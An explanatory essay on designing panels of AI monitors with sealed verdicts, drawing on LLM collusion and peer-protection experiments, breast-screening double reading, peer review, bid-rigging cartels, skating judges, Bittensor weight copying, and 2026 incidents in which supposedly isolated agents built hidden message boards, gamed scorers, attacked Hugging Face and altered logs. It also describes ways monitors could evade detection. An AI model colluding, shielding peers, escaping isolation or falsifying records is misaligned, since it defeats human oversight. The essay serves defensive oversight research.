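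A replication with five of the models confirmed that they protected peers and generally did so more after a good relationship, although some rates differed considerably from the original. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models in that comparison, protection of the AI peer and the human did not differ significantly. The models may therefore be reluctant to cause serious consequences for anyone, rather than especially loyal to other AI systems.

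Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the further objection that the experiment's structure may have produced the result and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to preserve their peers. Song told Kahn that the team did not know the cause, but the practical implications were the same.

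That seems right for a company choosing monitors, since an inflated review is harmful whatever its cause. But the test included a threat that most case files can omit. A monitor can judge the database request without knowing that the company will retire the agent after another violation, or that the monitor and the agent have worked well together before. Leaving these facts out is a more direct safeguard than sealing the verdicts, since three monitors could still separately make the same excuse for the agent.

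### Looking for collusion inside the models

Collusion between monitors is harder to detect outside an experiment, because their messages may show no sign of it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained simple classifiers, called probes, to give each agent a suspicion score based on the numbers inside the model as it processes text. They then combined the scores for the whole group.

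The researchers trained the detectors on simulated committees in which some agents had instructions to collude. They then tested the detectors, without retraining, on a card game in which colluders communicated through hidden signals. A detector's score was how often it ranked a colluding run above an honest one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each of four open models, the best detector scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and was given some examples from the committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

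Those scores describe the best of several methods for each model, and no single method was best across all the tasks. Rose and colleagues explain that a universally best method is unlikely to exist because the right way to combine the agents' scores depends on how many agents are colluding and how strongly each one's activity reveals it. An investigator knows neither in advance. For example, one very suspicious agent calls for a different test from five slightly suspicious ones.

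The detectors transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to, which is the more worrying case for a company. In one such setting, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of the collusion. Rose and colleagues also cite later work in which colluding agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still ranked most runs correctly, but a fixed alarm threshold could miss many more collusive runs.

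A company can use this method only on models whose internal activity it can read. If an outside supplier provides a monitor through an online service, the supplier would have to run the probe, even when its own monitor is under suspicion.

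## Trials of blind and open second opinions among people

Breast-screening programmes provide the closest test of sealed verdicts among people. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader knows the first reader's decision in open reading but not in blind reading. Most cancers are eventually found, so a programme can count its mistakes, which a company can seldom do for actions that AI monitors flag.

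### Two readers and one mammogram

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found only one earlier study that directly compared blind and open reading in a screening programme. In that study, a programme in the south of the Netherlands switched between the two every month from July 2009 to July 2011. It recalled a woman if either reader wanted her recalled.

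Readers examined 44,491 screenings blind and 42,996 openly. The programme recalled 3.3% of women under blind reading and 2.8% under open reading, with false alarm rates of 2.6% and 2.2%. Blind reading found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 screenings and open reading found 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all cancers, including those that appeared in the two years after screening, blind reading caught 83% and open reading caught 76%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

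Per 1,000 women, blind reading would therefore lead to about 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening. For each extra cancer found, about four women without cancer would have further tests.

In this programme, one reader's recall was enough to bring a woman back, so a second reader who copied a recall changed nothing. Open reading probably lowered the recall rate because some second readers saw that a colleague had passed a woman and then passed her too. First readers may also have recalled fewer women when they knew a colleague would see their decisions. On a panel where any "unsafe" verdict blocks an action, monitor B would make the equivalent mistake if it detected the new account but answered "safe" because monitor A did.

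### When a third reader settles disagreements

English screening centres send disagreements to a third reader or a small group, and blind reading seems to reduce recalls there. Cooper and colleagues examined records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader did not know the first reader's decision.

When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, an open second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time, and a blind one 69.8% of the time. When the first reader passed her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether blind or open. English readers therefore seem to have copied recalls but not passes. A copied recall never reaches the third reader, who might have found it unnecessary.

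After the third reading, centres recalled 3.96% of women for further tests under blind reading and 4.16% under open reading, a difference of about two women per 1,000. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer under blind reading and 20.6% under open reading. Both methods caught practically the same share of all cancers, 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% with open reading. Blind readers disagreed slightly more often, so the third reader had about two more cases per 1,000 women to settle.

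Blinding may not have caused all of this, because it was not randomly assigned. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though they had no earlier decision to copy, so those centres may have had better readers or different patients. The result was similar at six centres that used both arrangements, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

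Dutch researchers also estimated what a third reader would have done in their programme. A radiologist reviewed the disagreements from 84,927 screenings and decided which women to recall.

| Arrangement | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Share of all cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, either reader can recall | 2.8% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Blind, either reader can recall | 3.4% | 22.3% | 83.2% |
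| Open, third reader settles disagreements | 2.3% | 27.5% | 72.7% |
| Blind, third reader settles disagreements | 2.2% | 31.2% | 76.0% |

Blind reading with a third reader would have caught the same share of cancers as open reading without one, while recalling about a fifth fewer women. But the third reader would have dismissed some cancers that only one of the first two readers had noticed. The radiologist was reviewing old images with no patient waiting, so decisions in a working clinic might differ.

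These effects should run in the same direction for AI monitors that copy each other when they can, because the effects depend more on the counting rule than on human psychology. If any objection blocks an action, sealing preserves more objections, both correct and mistaken. If split verdicts go to a human, sealing sends the human more cases and can prevent some needless blocks. The sizes of the effects will not carry over, because fewer than 1% of the women screened had cancer, and harm may be far more common among flagged actions.

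### Whom second readers follow

Second readers follow some first readers more than others. In breast screening in north-east Scotland, the second reader starts blind but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023), de Vries, Staff and colleagues studied 83,265 cases read by pairs drawn from 11 readers. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, and less when the second reader was more experienced.

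Agreement was not significantly linked to recall rates or the number of cancers found. This is only weak evidence that deference did no harm, because some pairs had read few cases together and the study did not include cancers found between screenings. The records also did not show who had looked. De Vries and colleagues suggest that open reading could help newly qualified readers learn.

Deferring to a more experienced colleague can be a sensible use of evidence, and some language models similarly defer to agents with a good record. But a junior reader may also agree with a senior one out of reluctance to contradict them, or to save effort. Mammogram readers in England each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and Cooper and colleagues did not measure how these readers used the first opinion. An AI monitor that starts each case in a fresh context has no senior colleague to offend and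 does not tire over a shift. If fatigue and reluctance to contradict seniors cause much of the copying in clinics, AI monitors might copy less, though the experiments on language models show that they also copy for other reasons.

People also respond differently to a machine's opinion than to a person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women, marked up by either another radiologist or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they were told whether the first opinion came from a person or the AI, and in 13.6% when they were not.

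Scepticism may not be the only reason for this. The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot, because most were false alarms, many of them harmless calcium deposits that a radiologist could recognise. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms to begin with. Readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly.

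The experiment is most relevant to the person who decides cases where the monitors disagree. It suggests that people can reject a machine's mistaken warning, but sometimes reject a correct one too. A company could have this reviewer read the case file and record a judgement before seeing the monitors' verdicts.

### Reviewers who saw invented scores

Screening records cannot show exactly how much a visible opinion moves a judge, because the first reader's opinion usually reflects something in the image. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Social Influence among Experts* by inventing the opinions. They recruited 277 medical school researchers to review 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer first gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores supposedly given by other reviewers, all higher or all lower than their own, and could revise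 their score.

Reviewers changed their scores in 47.1% of these reviews, nearly always by one point and in all but one case towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, reviewers could revise their scores without seeing any others, and none did. The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so a wish to avoid open disagreement can't explain much of the effect. Revising was also reasonable, since genuine scores from other experts would have been worth taking into account. But small changes can matter when few proposals win. The researchers calculated that only two of the six winners would still have won under the revised scores.

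This kind of influence plausibly carries over to AI monitors, because it does not require an audience. Among the human reviewers, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was largest in fields with few women. The most highly cited researchers changed theirs about 24 points less often than others. These patterns probably reflect people's standing and their confidence in it, and there is no reason to expect them among AI monitors.

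Criticism seems to influence reviewers more than praise does. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which winning proposals received up to $50,000 each. On average, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.73 points after seeing lower scores from others and raised them by 0.46 points after seeing higher ones.

The true difference may be smaller. Reviewers who had given a top score could only see lower ones, so reviewers at the two ends of the scale were not tested in the same way. Reviewers with middling scores could see either higher or lower ones. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, they lowered their scores by an average of 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. When the researchers also controlled for the original score, the figures were 0.66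 and 0.50.

In the second experiment, reviewers explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal's weaknesses, and some admitted that they had missed problems. Lane and colleagues suggest that reviewers may fear looking too lenient, which is a human concern. But a low score can also prompt a judge to look for a flaw they overlooked, and an AI monitor could do the same. The models in Hu and Qu's study likewise changed their verdicts far more often when pushed towards "unsafe" than when pushed towards "safe".

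Neither experiment can show whether seeing real scores would have improved the reviewers' judgement, because the scores were invented and nobody knew how the proposals would turn out. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviews such trials and concludes that they show changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than any improvement in their judgement.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

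A second opinion can fail badly when its purpose is to confirm a conclusion someone has already reached. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and later examiners confirmed the match knowing that a colleague had already made it. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that the authorities arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. They released him when Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

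Fingerprint examiners analyse the print from the scene, compare it with a suspect's, evaluate whether the two match, and ask another examiner to verify the result. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that a panel of experts listed a failure to follow these steps properly among the primary causes of the FBI's mistake. The Inspector General also found that the examiners had overlooked "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006).

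A second fingerprint examiner's check adds little if it starts from the first examiner's conclusion. An examiner who expects a match may look for similarities and explain away differences. In blind verification, the second examiner receives both prints but isn't told the conclusion, which removes one source of that expectation.

A blind examiner comparing the same pair of prints might also have misidentified Mayfield, because his print did resemble the one on the bag. One case cannot show how much of the error came from the resemblance and how much from knowing the first result.

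If a laboratory sends prints for blind verification only when the first examiner has proposed a match, the second examiner can guess the first conclusion. A panel of AI monitors has the same problem if it sees only actions already marked as suspicious. A company could mix ordinary actions into the panel's work so that receiving a case would reveal less about it.

The expert panel's verdicts were partly sealed. Its members met for two days, watched a presentation by the chief of the FBI's fingerprint unit, and interviewed FBI staff. Each then wrote a separate report. Writing separately made it harder for them to copy one another's conclusions, but they had all heard the same account from the unit whose work they were examining.

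Fingerprint examiners face some human pressures, such as loyalty to colleagues or the strain of a famous case. There is still reason to hide the first verdict from AI judges, because they are also prone to anchoring.

### Judging first and talking afterwards

Reviewers at many scientific conferences judge each paper separately, then read one another's reviews and discuss them. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first person to speak sways the result. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

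The researchers randomly divided the papers into two groups. For the first group, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and then asked the most critical one to contribute. For the second, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers to take part kept the participants similar in the two groups. Not everyone complied, but the requests made a large difference to who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first speakers had originally given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

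The first group had 21% of its papers accepted and the second had 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the first speaker led the others, the first group should have had the higher rate. Final scores averaged 3.47 in the first group and 3.48 in the second. Reviewers did move towards each other, reducing the spread of scores on a paper by about a fifth in both groups. Favourable first speakers lowered their scores a little and critical ones raised theirs, while changes by the other reviewers kept the overall average almost the same.

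This is consistent with the other findings because the studies varied different things. An open reader of mammograms learns a colleague's decision before making her own. The grant reviewers had already given a score, but the invented scores they saw all pointed the same way. The conference reviewers had also given scores, but their colleagues' real scores lay both above and below the average, so the changes largely cancelled out. They could also read every review before the discussion, so they learned little about each other's positions from the opening comment. The conference trial changed only the order of speaking, so it did not compare reviewers who could see each other's reviews with reviewers who could not.

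The result gives some support to letting a panel of monitors discuss their verdicts after the reveal. Which monitor speaks first may matter less once each has recorded a verdict and can read the others. This part of the finding could carry over from conference reviewers to monitors because it depends on what each judge knows. But reviewers can ignore a discussion or defend a view they have written down, while a language model must answer a new prompt and may give way more easily.

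Agreement after a discussion does not show that the group is right, because a lone dissenter may have dropped a correct warning. The first verdicts should therefore stay on record. Stelmakh and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which separate groups discussed the same hospital records or grant applications. Discussion increased agreement within each group, but agreement between the groups did not improve and often fell. If discussion reliably led people to the correct judgement, the groups should also have moved closer to each other.

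A company could run a similar test on its monitors by giving the same cases to two panels that cannot communicate with each other. The cases would need known answers, since similar models share many of their errors. Comparing each panel's accuracy before and after discussion would show whether the discussion had corrected mistakes or only removed dissent.

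## Records of cartels, sports judges, network validators and isolated AI agents

The radiologists and reviewers in those trials had little to gain by defeating a blind procedure. Members of price-fixing cartels, some skating judges, the validators of an AI network and, in 2026, AI agents under test all had an incentive to try, and weeks or years to do so. Their records show how well secrecy and separation work against participants who want to get around them, although none of these groups was judging flagged actions.

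### Taking turns at the low bid

In the 1950s, American utilities and public agencies bought much of their heavy electrical equipment through sealed bids. According to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*, executives from General Electric, Westinghouse and most of their competitors met in hotels, homes and resorts to agree on prices and divide up the market. One of their methods was the "phase of the moon" system, which set when each firm would bid low or high. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) explains that the losing firms bid slightly more than the chosen winner so that the bids looked competitive. Five of the firms met 25 times in the year to October 1959.

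In *Business Adventures*, Brooks (1969) reports the government's charge that the firms rigged "nominally sealed bids" in advance and allotted each company a percentage of the business. The seal kept each firm from reading the others' bids, but each could already work them out from the calendar. Two monitors that coordinate by case number would defeat a seal in the same way. A firm could still have secretly undercut the chosen winner, as the theory of bidding rings predicts. But it expected to keep meeting the same rivals, and undercutting them would have risked its own future turns to win.

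In 1961 a federal judge sentenced 29 companies and 44 executives for rigging sales of about $7 billion of electrical equipment over seven years, and sent seven of the executives to jail for 30 days. The government believed the conspiracy had lasted nearly 25 years. It came to light because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, noticed a run of almost identical bids and told the Justice Department. Then a court jailed four Ohio businessmen in another antitrust case, which frightened some of the electrical executives into testifying in return for immunity.

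Collusion in a panel of monitors would be harder to detect this way, because a good panel should return identical verdicts on most cases, whereas nearly identical bids on a complicated generator are suspicious. The threat of jail also doesn't work on software monitors, so a company can't count on one of them confessing.

Coordination continued after the meetings ended. According to a working paper from the FTC, the US competition regulator, General Electric later promised that any discount it gave one buyer would also go to everyone who had ordered in the previous six months. This made discounts expensive for General Electric, so Westinghouse had less reason to fear being undercut. Westinghouse adopted a similar policy in early 1964. The Justice Department found no evidence of a conspiracy, but it saw the policies as a way of keeping both firms to the same prices through public announcements.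 It eventually got the companies to agree to a ban. Suppliers of AI monitors could do something similar by publishing their monitors' instructions. Each could then match the others' leniency without any contact, even if individual verdicts were sealed.

The cartel's history does not show whether open bidding would have been worse. *Comparing open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano, 2011) studied timber sales by the US Forest Service, which used both formats. Sealed auctions sometimes raised more money, and they attracted more small bidders, who also won more of the timber. This fits the theory that sealing hampers rings, but small firms may also have skipped open auctions because a large mill could see their bids and top them. The paper shows that a model in which firms decide whether to take part can account for the pattern, so higher revenue is weak evidence that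 sealing broke up any rings. A panel would not get the benefit of extra bidders, because the company decides which monitors take part.

### What sealed records reveal afterwards

Even when sealed bids fail to prevent collusion, they leave a record that investigators can search for patterns competing firms would not produce. *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) examined about 42,000 auctions for Japanese government construction projects, worth about $40 billion in total. Each project had a secret maximum price, and if every bid was above it, the firms bid again.

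If two competing firms almost tie in the first round, each should have about an even chance of bidding lower in the second. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, report that the lowest bidder in the first round stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest bids had been almost equal. The second and third bidders, by contrast, swapped places about half the time. The firms had probably chosen the winner beforehand, so the others only had to lose. Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects, or roughly 37% of the total.

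A related test compares the narrow winners and losers of close contests. Firms that already hold a contract often win it again for honest reasons, such as lower costs. But if the two lowest bids are almost equal, those advantages have largely cancelled out, and the narrow winner should be no more likely to hold the old contract than the narrow loser. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati secretly agreed that each would keep the school districts it already supplied. Among close bids there, roughly three quarters or more of the winners were existing suppliers, compared with about a fifth of the losers. In the rest of Ohio, narrow winners and losers were about equally likely to be existing suppliers.

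A company could apply this test to its monitors' confidence figures. Suppose that monitor C's supplier also built some of the company's agents. The cases that C narrowly calls "safe" should closely resemble those it narrowly calls "unsafe", so that supplier's agents should appear in a similar share of each. If they appear in 60% of C's narrow approvals but only 20% of its narrow objections, C is probably favouring them. The test would not show why, since C might share the agents' blind spots without sharing an aim. It also needs many close cases, and it cannot be run if the panel records only "safe" or "unsafe".

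Such tests have limits even in auctions. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bids alone often do not justify legal action. A company needs less proof to replace a monitor than a court would require, but monitors might adapt to its tests. In a separate working paper, Kawai and Nakabayashi describe how firms changed their bidding after the researchers disclosed information, which suggests that the firms kept colluding and were hiding the evidence. A supplier that knew which pattern the company was looking for could do the same.

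Records can also help the colluders, as Stigler warned. Chassang and Kawai report that collusion is harder to maintain when losing bids are hidden and when the winner is uncertain. When a Japanese ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price, prices fell, although the researchers would have expected honest competitors to charge more. Their explanation is that the scores were subjective and somewhat unpredictable, so a cartel could no longer guarantee that its chosen firm would win, and its members found it harder to tell whether others were keeping the agreement.

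### Anonymous judges in figure skating

Figure skating went further and hid its judges' names permanently. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge said that the head of the French skating federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for a Russian vote for the French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew this account. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians gold medals too, and the International Skating Union suspended both the judge and the federation's head.

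A sealed verdict would have done little to prevent the alleged trade, because the trade covered two separate competitions. Neither side needed to see the other's mark before giving its own, as long as both could check the published marks afterwards to see whether the other had delivered.

The Skating Union therefore stopped showing which judge had given which mark, and had a computer randomly choose which judges' marks would count. A judge who had sold a vote could then not prove that she had delivered it, or be sure that it had affected the result. But journalists, researchers and fans could no longer see which judges favoured their own country.

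In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014), the economist Eric Zitzewitz measured how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country sat on the panel. This advantage combines the judge's own favouritism with any votes the judge obtained from others, and it can be estimated without knowing who gave which mark. It grew slightly after the reform, but the increase may not be due to anonymity, because the Skating Union replaced its whole scoring system at about the same time. Still, the result gives no sign that anonymity reduced the bias. In 2016 the Union went back to publishing the judges' names with their marks.

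Sealing verdicts until the reveal doesn't deprive the auditor of any information, because each verdict has a name on it once the round is over. Keeping verdicts anonymous permanently might make it harder for monitors to trade them across several cases, but it also prevents anyone outside from discovering that monitor C approves whatever its supplier's agents request. If the named verdicts are shown only to an auditor, the auditor can still find such a pattern.

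The random draw is also a poor fit for a panel of monitors. Suppose that A and C approve everything, that three honest monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions independently, and that the majority decides. If all five verdicts count, a harmful action passes when at least one honest monitor misses it, which happens 48.8% of the time. If the company instead draws three of the five verdicts at random, the figure is

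0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.104 = 52.6%.

The three terms cover draws with both colluders, one colluder and none. The draw makes the panel slightly worse because it discards honest verdicts. It could still be worthwhile against judges who trade favours and need to know that those favours will be returned, but not against monitors that simply share an aim.

An earlier paper by Zitzewitz, *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, suggests a different remedy. He found national bias in both figure skating and ski jumping. In ski jumping, a central body chose the Olympic judges and was less likely to pick the more biased ones, and the other judges on a panel tended to offset a biased judge's scores. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges and were more likely to pick biased ones, and judges appeared to trade votes. The sports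 differ in other ways too, so the selection method may not explain all of this. Still, a company would be wise to choose the panel itself, because a supplier that chooses which of its monitors serve has an obvious reason to send a lenient one.

### Validators that copied published scores

Bittensor has a longer record of sealed scores among automated judges. It is a network of separate markets, called subnets, where "miners" provide AI services and "validators" score them. The scores determine how much each miner earns. Validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus, which gives more weight to validators with more money staked on them.

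The Bittensor network published all its validators' scores, and some validators stopped doing their own tests. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how large copiers waited for the others' scores, worked out the consensus and submitted it as their own. They saved the cost of testing and could earn more than any honest validator.

Suppose, for example, that three honest validators with equal stakes divide 100 points between two miners, giving 70 and 30, 60 and 40, and 50 and 50. The middle score for each miner is the consensus, here 60 and 40. The network counts a validator's score for each miner only up to the consensus, so the validators get credit for 90, 100 and 90 points, an average of about 93. A copier that submits 60 and 40 gets credit for all 100. Disagreement among honest validators lowers their average credit but not the copier's.

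Bittensor delays publishing validators' scores to discourage copying. Its *Commit Reveal* explains that, on subnets that turn the feature on, the network encrypts each validator's scores and reveals them automatically after a set period. By then the scores are out of date, so a validator that copies them should drift away from the consensus. In earlier versions, validators revealed their own scores and could withhold them after seeing the others', which the automatic reveal prevents.

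The working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested the delay by simulation. It took real scores from 30 subnets and added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake, which always submitted the latest consensus available to it. The paper then compared this copier's earnings per unit of stake with those of the median validator as the delay grew, up to about a day.

A copier that earns less than the median validator should lose support, because people who lend their stake to validators would do better with an honest one. But copying remains worthwhile for the copier until its earnings fall to 82% of the median validator's, because it would pay an 18% fee if it lent its own stake to another validator instead.

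| Copier's earnings relative to the median validator | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| Never below 100% with the delays tested | 10 |
| Below 100% with a long enough delay, but always above 82% | 20 |
| 82% or less | 0 |

The delay needed to bring the copier's earnings below the median validator's ranged from 1.2 hours on five subnets to 22.8 hours on two. On most of the 20 subnets, delays longer than six hours helped little more. On several of these, the copier still earned about 95% as much as the median validator.

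The simulation used less than two days of records, and the other validators did not react to the copier or to the delay, so it is only a rough guide to what happened once subnets adopted the feature. But it shows that hiding new scores can fail when old ones still predict them well.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* explains the reason with a simple case. Suppose the correct scores have an even chance of switching between two sets each round. A copier that uses the last round's scores is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs it 10 and honest testing costs 1 per round, copying loses 5 per round on average, so testing is better. But if the correct scores change in only one round out of 20, copying loses just 0.5 on average and is the better choice. Bittensor says that the feature makes copying impossible, but later on the same page says that nothing can prevent it if the ranking of miners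 hardly changes. It advises subnet owners to demand continual improvement from miners, so that old scores soon become wrong.

Monitoring resembles the slow subnets because the best guess rarely changes. If only one flagged action in 100 is harmful, a lazy monitor can answer "safe" every time, without even copying old verdicts. The table compares this monitor with a careful one that misses 20% of harmful actions and objects to 10% of harmless ones. The panel in the last row consists of three other careful monitors, and the comparison assumes that all the careful monitors err independently.

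| | Careful monitor | Monitor that always answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right verdict | 89.9% | 99.0% |
| Catches a harmful action | 80% | 0% |
| Agrees with the panel's majority | 87.6% | 96.3% |

The lazy monitor scores better on accuracy and on agreement, although it is useless. A company that kept the monitors with the highest agreement would slowly fill its panel with lazy ones, even if it sealed every verdict. Cases with known answers would expose them. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* suggests occasional tests of this kind for validators, with penalties large enough to make up for how rarely the tests happen.

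The paper also cautions against identifying copiers from their scores alone. An honest validator with a slow connection may always seem to follow another, and two validators whose scores rise and fall in turn can each appear to copy the other. Similarly, a monitor that often matches A's verdict a few seconds later may only be slower.

### Isolated agents that found a way to talk

Unlike cartel members and skating judges, who could always meet in private, software monitors can communicate privately only if the system running them leaves a channel open. Two incidents in 2026 showed that separate contexts may not close every channel.

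In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the nonprofit evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a shared message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, mostly to find ways to fool the software that scored their tests. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for clues about the scoring.

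According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

The agents had used an earlier message board. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes through an internal service they all used to install software. Heavy agent activity later brought the service down, and OpenAI's rebuild in early July happened to erase the board. By 8 July the agents had made another. An OpenAI team had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise how important the messages were.

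OpenAI believes the habit began in training where it allowed agents to work together, and then spread to settings where it did not. Impossible tasks encouraged it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The pairs of agents that Cahyono studied also started to collude under a rule they could not satisfy.

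The other incident happened earlier but became public later. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published in September, describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public wikis, mainly an almost abandoned German one. The agents used more than 3,700 names over about six weeks. OpenAI had given them timed research questions and let them read the internet but not post on it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and her colleagues could read the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so they know more about what the agents did than about why they did it.

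*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had revealed it. The European Commission later said that it had received a report from the company, but did not say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose what had happened. The two incidents show that separation can fail on a large scale, but the public record is too incomplete to establish how often it does.

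These agents were solving problems rather than judging one another, and they had far more freedom than a monitor needs. A monitor that receives a case file and returns one word and a number can run without internet access, shared storage or any software to install. But some monitors need tools. For example, monitor B may have to query a database to look up the new account in the company's records. If A and C can see that query, or a note that B saves in the database, B can send them messages that way. The wiki case shows that read-only access does not reliably prevent this. It would be safer to give each monitor its own copy of the records and delete that copy after the verdict.

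A panel also gives its members an unusually good reason to share answers. Answers were valuable on the wiki because many agents had received questions that others had already answered, and on a panel every monitor gets the same question by design. If one monitor starts after another has finished, anything the first left behind could contain the answer. Starting all the monitors together reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if they can exchange messages while they work.

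An auditor could not detect such a leak from a cryptographic commitment, because C's hash would be just as valid if C had first read A's verdict on a hidden board. The auditor also cannot always trust the logs. In the July incident, the agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations, all minor, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. If an agent could alter its log before the panel read it, the same false entry would mislead every monitor. The company should therefore record actions somewhere the agent cannot reach.

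Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Their figures are best read as estimates, both for this reason and because their data missed a small part of the agents' activity.

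A company can test its panel's separation without reading transcripts. It could send all three monitors the same file for each of a set of harmless cases, but add an alarming entry to A's copy in a randomly chosen half of them. A should answer "unsafe" much more often in that half. If B and C do too, A's verdict or its evidence is reaching them by a route the company has overlooked. If they don't, the company has ruled out a constant leak, but not a channel the monitors use only when they have a reason to.
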